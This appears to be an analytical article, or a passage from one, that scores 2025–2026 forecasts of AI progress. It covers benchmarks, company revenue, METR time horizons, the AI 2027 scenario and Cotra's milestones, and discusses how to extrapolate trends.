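| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
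| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, three were too low and two were too high. Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

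People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's AI progress no better than those who expected them later. A good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead is therefore weak evidence that someone's forecast for AGI is right.

Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey's starting value was out of date. The survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. If forecasters multiplied the survey's figure, they expected 3.4-fold growth, while the companies achieved about 4.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure accounts for about half the error.

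LEAP had a similar problem with a question about how much work people do with AI's help. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the result was 5.7%. But the panelists had seen a baseline of 2% for late 2024, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, AI use grew 1.4-fold, less than the doubling the forecasters expected, even though their 4% forecast was too low.

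Revenue kept exceeding forecasts in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast for leading AI companies at the end of the year was $225 billion, which may be an overcorrection.

### Time horizons and a hindcast

In spring 2026, LEAP asked participants to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd dates the three-hour mark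 to April.

The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of

$$\frac{8.4 \text{ months}}{\log_2(3.4/1.5)} \approx 7.1 \text{ months}$$

which is METR's old estimate of the trend. A four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. Todd considers that forecast on track, but the question is still open. 80,000 Hours put the best models at only about three hours in September, so the experts may yet turn out to be closer.

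Their longer forecast is stranger. The median expert gave even odds that models would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. Together with 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, that implies a doubling about every two and a half to three years. Even with a doubling every seven months from the May result, models would reach eight hours in early 2027.

There are enough results on the 50% time horizon for a simple hindcast. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, at about one hour. The next table extrapolates from that figure to the release dates of two later models.

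| | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 3.1 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 7.3 hours | 10.4 hours |
| Measured | 12–14 hours | at least 16 hours |
| METR's 95% interval | 5.3–66 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The line with a four-month doubling time is within METR's interval both times, though below the central estimates. The seven-month line is below both intervals, too low by a factor of about four. The measured values imply a doubling every three to three and a half months.

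The hindcast favours the recent slope over the long-run one, contrary to Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer histories usually give better forecasts. The four-month rate also benefits from hindsight. Todd recalls that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the old and new slopes. The AI 2027 forecasters also chose a middle rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) write in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that their median doubling time had been 5.5 months, midway between four and seven. In April, Kokotajlo cut it to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

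Averaging the two slopes limits the worst error but makes a moderate one likely. At the ECI's two rates, 6.4 and 14.2 points a year, the index would gain 13 or 28 points in two years. The average, a gain of 21, will be wrong by about 8 points whichever rate continues. A forecaster who can't tell which rate is right should give a range that includes both outcomes.

More elaborate methods can also overestimate. In the spring, Todd used Anthropic's version of the ECI to estimate Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success and got about 6 hours, nearly twice the measured figure. Extending the four-month trend from Opus 4.6's one hour would have given 1.4 hours, less than half the measured figure.

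### The open mathematics problem

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

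LEAP's experts were less pessimistic. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year, so the event was a surprise, but they had not ruled it out. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027, partly because of an expected gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

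A simple trend would have been little help in predicting when AI would first solve an open math problem, because every earlier attempt on record had failed. A forecaster could have extended the trend in FrontierMath scores instead, but would still have had to guess which score corresponded to solving an open problem.

### Forecasts that held

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. They were also extrapolating, but from the economy's past behaviour rather than from AI's abilities. Someone who had predicted job losses directly from benchmark scores would have done badly.

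Company leaders' boldest claims have a mixed record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* lists several, including Elon Musk's statement in December 2024 that AI would probably exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027 is still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made a similar company forecast specific enough to check and gave it about a 6% chance. Todd suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months", which works better for predictions about particular abilities than for claims about AGI.

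Cotra's forecasts for 2026 also look better when scored as probabilities. In January, Cotra listed ten tasks and gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of the first five by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of the other five. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks these forecasts in August. By then, AI had beaten a Pokémon game, solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and probably produced a passable visual novel. Cotra also counted a publishable mathematics result as achieved in spirit. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding.

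Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. But if each task had a constant monthly chance of success, the forecast probabilities imply about 3.7 successes by mid-August, and there were roughly four. The monthly chance should probably rise during the year as models improve, which would lower the expected number below 3.7 and put AI somewhat ahead of the forecasts. But ten tasks are too few to tell whether the forecasts were slightly slow or well calibrated.

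### AI 2027 as a test case

AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes AI automating programming, then AI research, and reaching superintelligence within one year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Todd says the scenario shows its authors' most likely year, which is earlier than their median. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% in all later years combined, with no later year above 10%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, so this forecaster should expect somewhat slower progress than the scenario describes.

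Many details of the AI 2027 scenario can be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. If something that takes three months in the scenario takes six in reality, the pace is 50%.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
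| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | Growth towards a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 104% of the pace, or 66% against a graph that contained an error |
| AI's effect on software research | Already noticeable at the start | Behind, mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of the starting point |

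When the AI Futures Project averaged its results by category of prediction, overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of them were about compute, so compute counted for more in those figures.

By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimated pace to 70 to 90%. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September, well above the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company. The scenario's biggest numerical error was in how much the public would worry about AI. It also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, which hadn't happened. The authors graded their own work, and the update left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which progress had been slow. Leaving these out probably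 made the pace look a little faster.

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This doesn't contradict the August figure, which covered many measures. In AI 2027, AI speeds up software research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. The group's 1.7-fold speed-up is for overall progress, including gains from compute. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally, algorithms would be improving 2.4 times as fast. At the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, the speed-up for algorithms would be only about 1.5-fold, which is behind the scenario.

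Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts got later during 2025, then earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and to November 2027 in August. His 80% range in August ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

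*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) similarly checks *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that openly available models would fall away, had little to do with the speed of progress.

### Is there a record for conditional forecasts?

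There is almost no record of how conditional forecasts of AI progress have fared since 2024. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. In one question, they estimated how likely AI progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a set of research tasks by 2027. Nobody can score their answers unless AI meets that condition.

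Lifland and colleagues, who wrote AI 2027, now also make conditional forecasts. They specify that their dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave the forecasts untested.

LEAP asked panelists to predict what share of the panel in 2030 would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. These figures are not scenario probabilities, because someone certain of those shares and someone very unsure could give identical answers. The institute first reported them as probabilities and corrected the wording after readers objected.

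The closest thing to a resolved conditional forecast is an informal one from March 2025, when Todd published figures for what AI could do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. The main sources of progress all kept working, so the condition held. By Todd's count, about three of the figures were on track and three or four were too slow. The condition was too vague, because "the trend" could have meant either of two trends.

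### One fast period

Most of the errors were in the same direction, but they largely share a cause, because the models that raised FrontierMath scores also brought in revenue, lengthened time horizons and solved open problems. A dozen misses with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 would carry about as much information as two independent ones. If reinforcement learning had stopped producing gains in mid-2025, many of the same forecasters would have been too optimistic, and the seven-month line might have been more accurate than the four-month one.

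The ranking of forecasters is uncertain for the same reason. Todd found experts more accurate than superforecasters, but any period of fast progress would produce that result if experts simply expect more progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate in an earlier contest. It covers 38 questions, on AI and other risks, that 169 people answered in 2022 and that had resolved by mid-2025.

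Correcting for past errors by predicting faster progress in every future forecast would be risky. Cotra decided against automatically raising the odds of the most extreme milestones, partly because tasks that are easy to specify in a forecast are also easier for AI.
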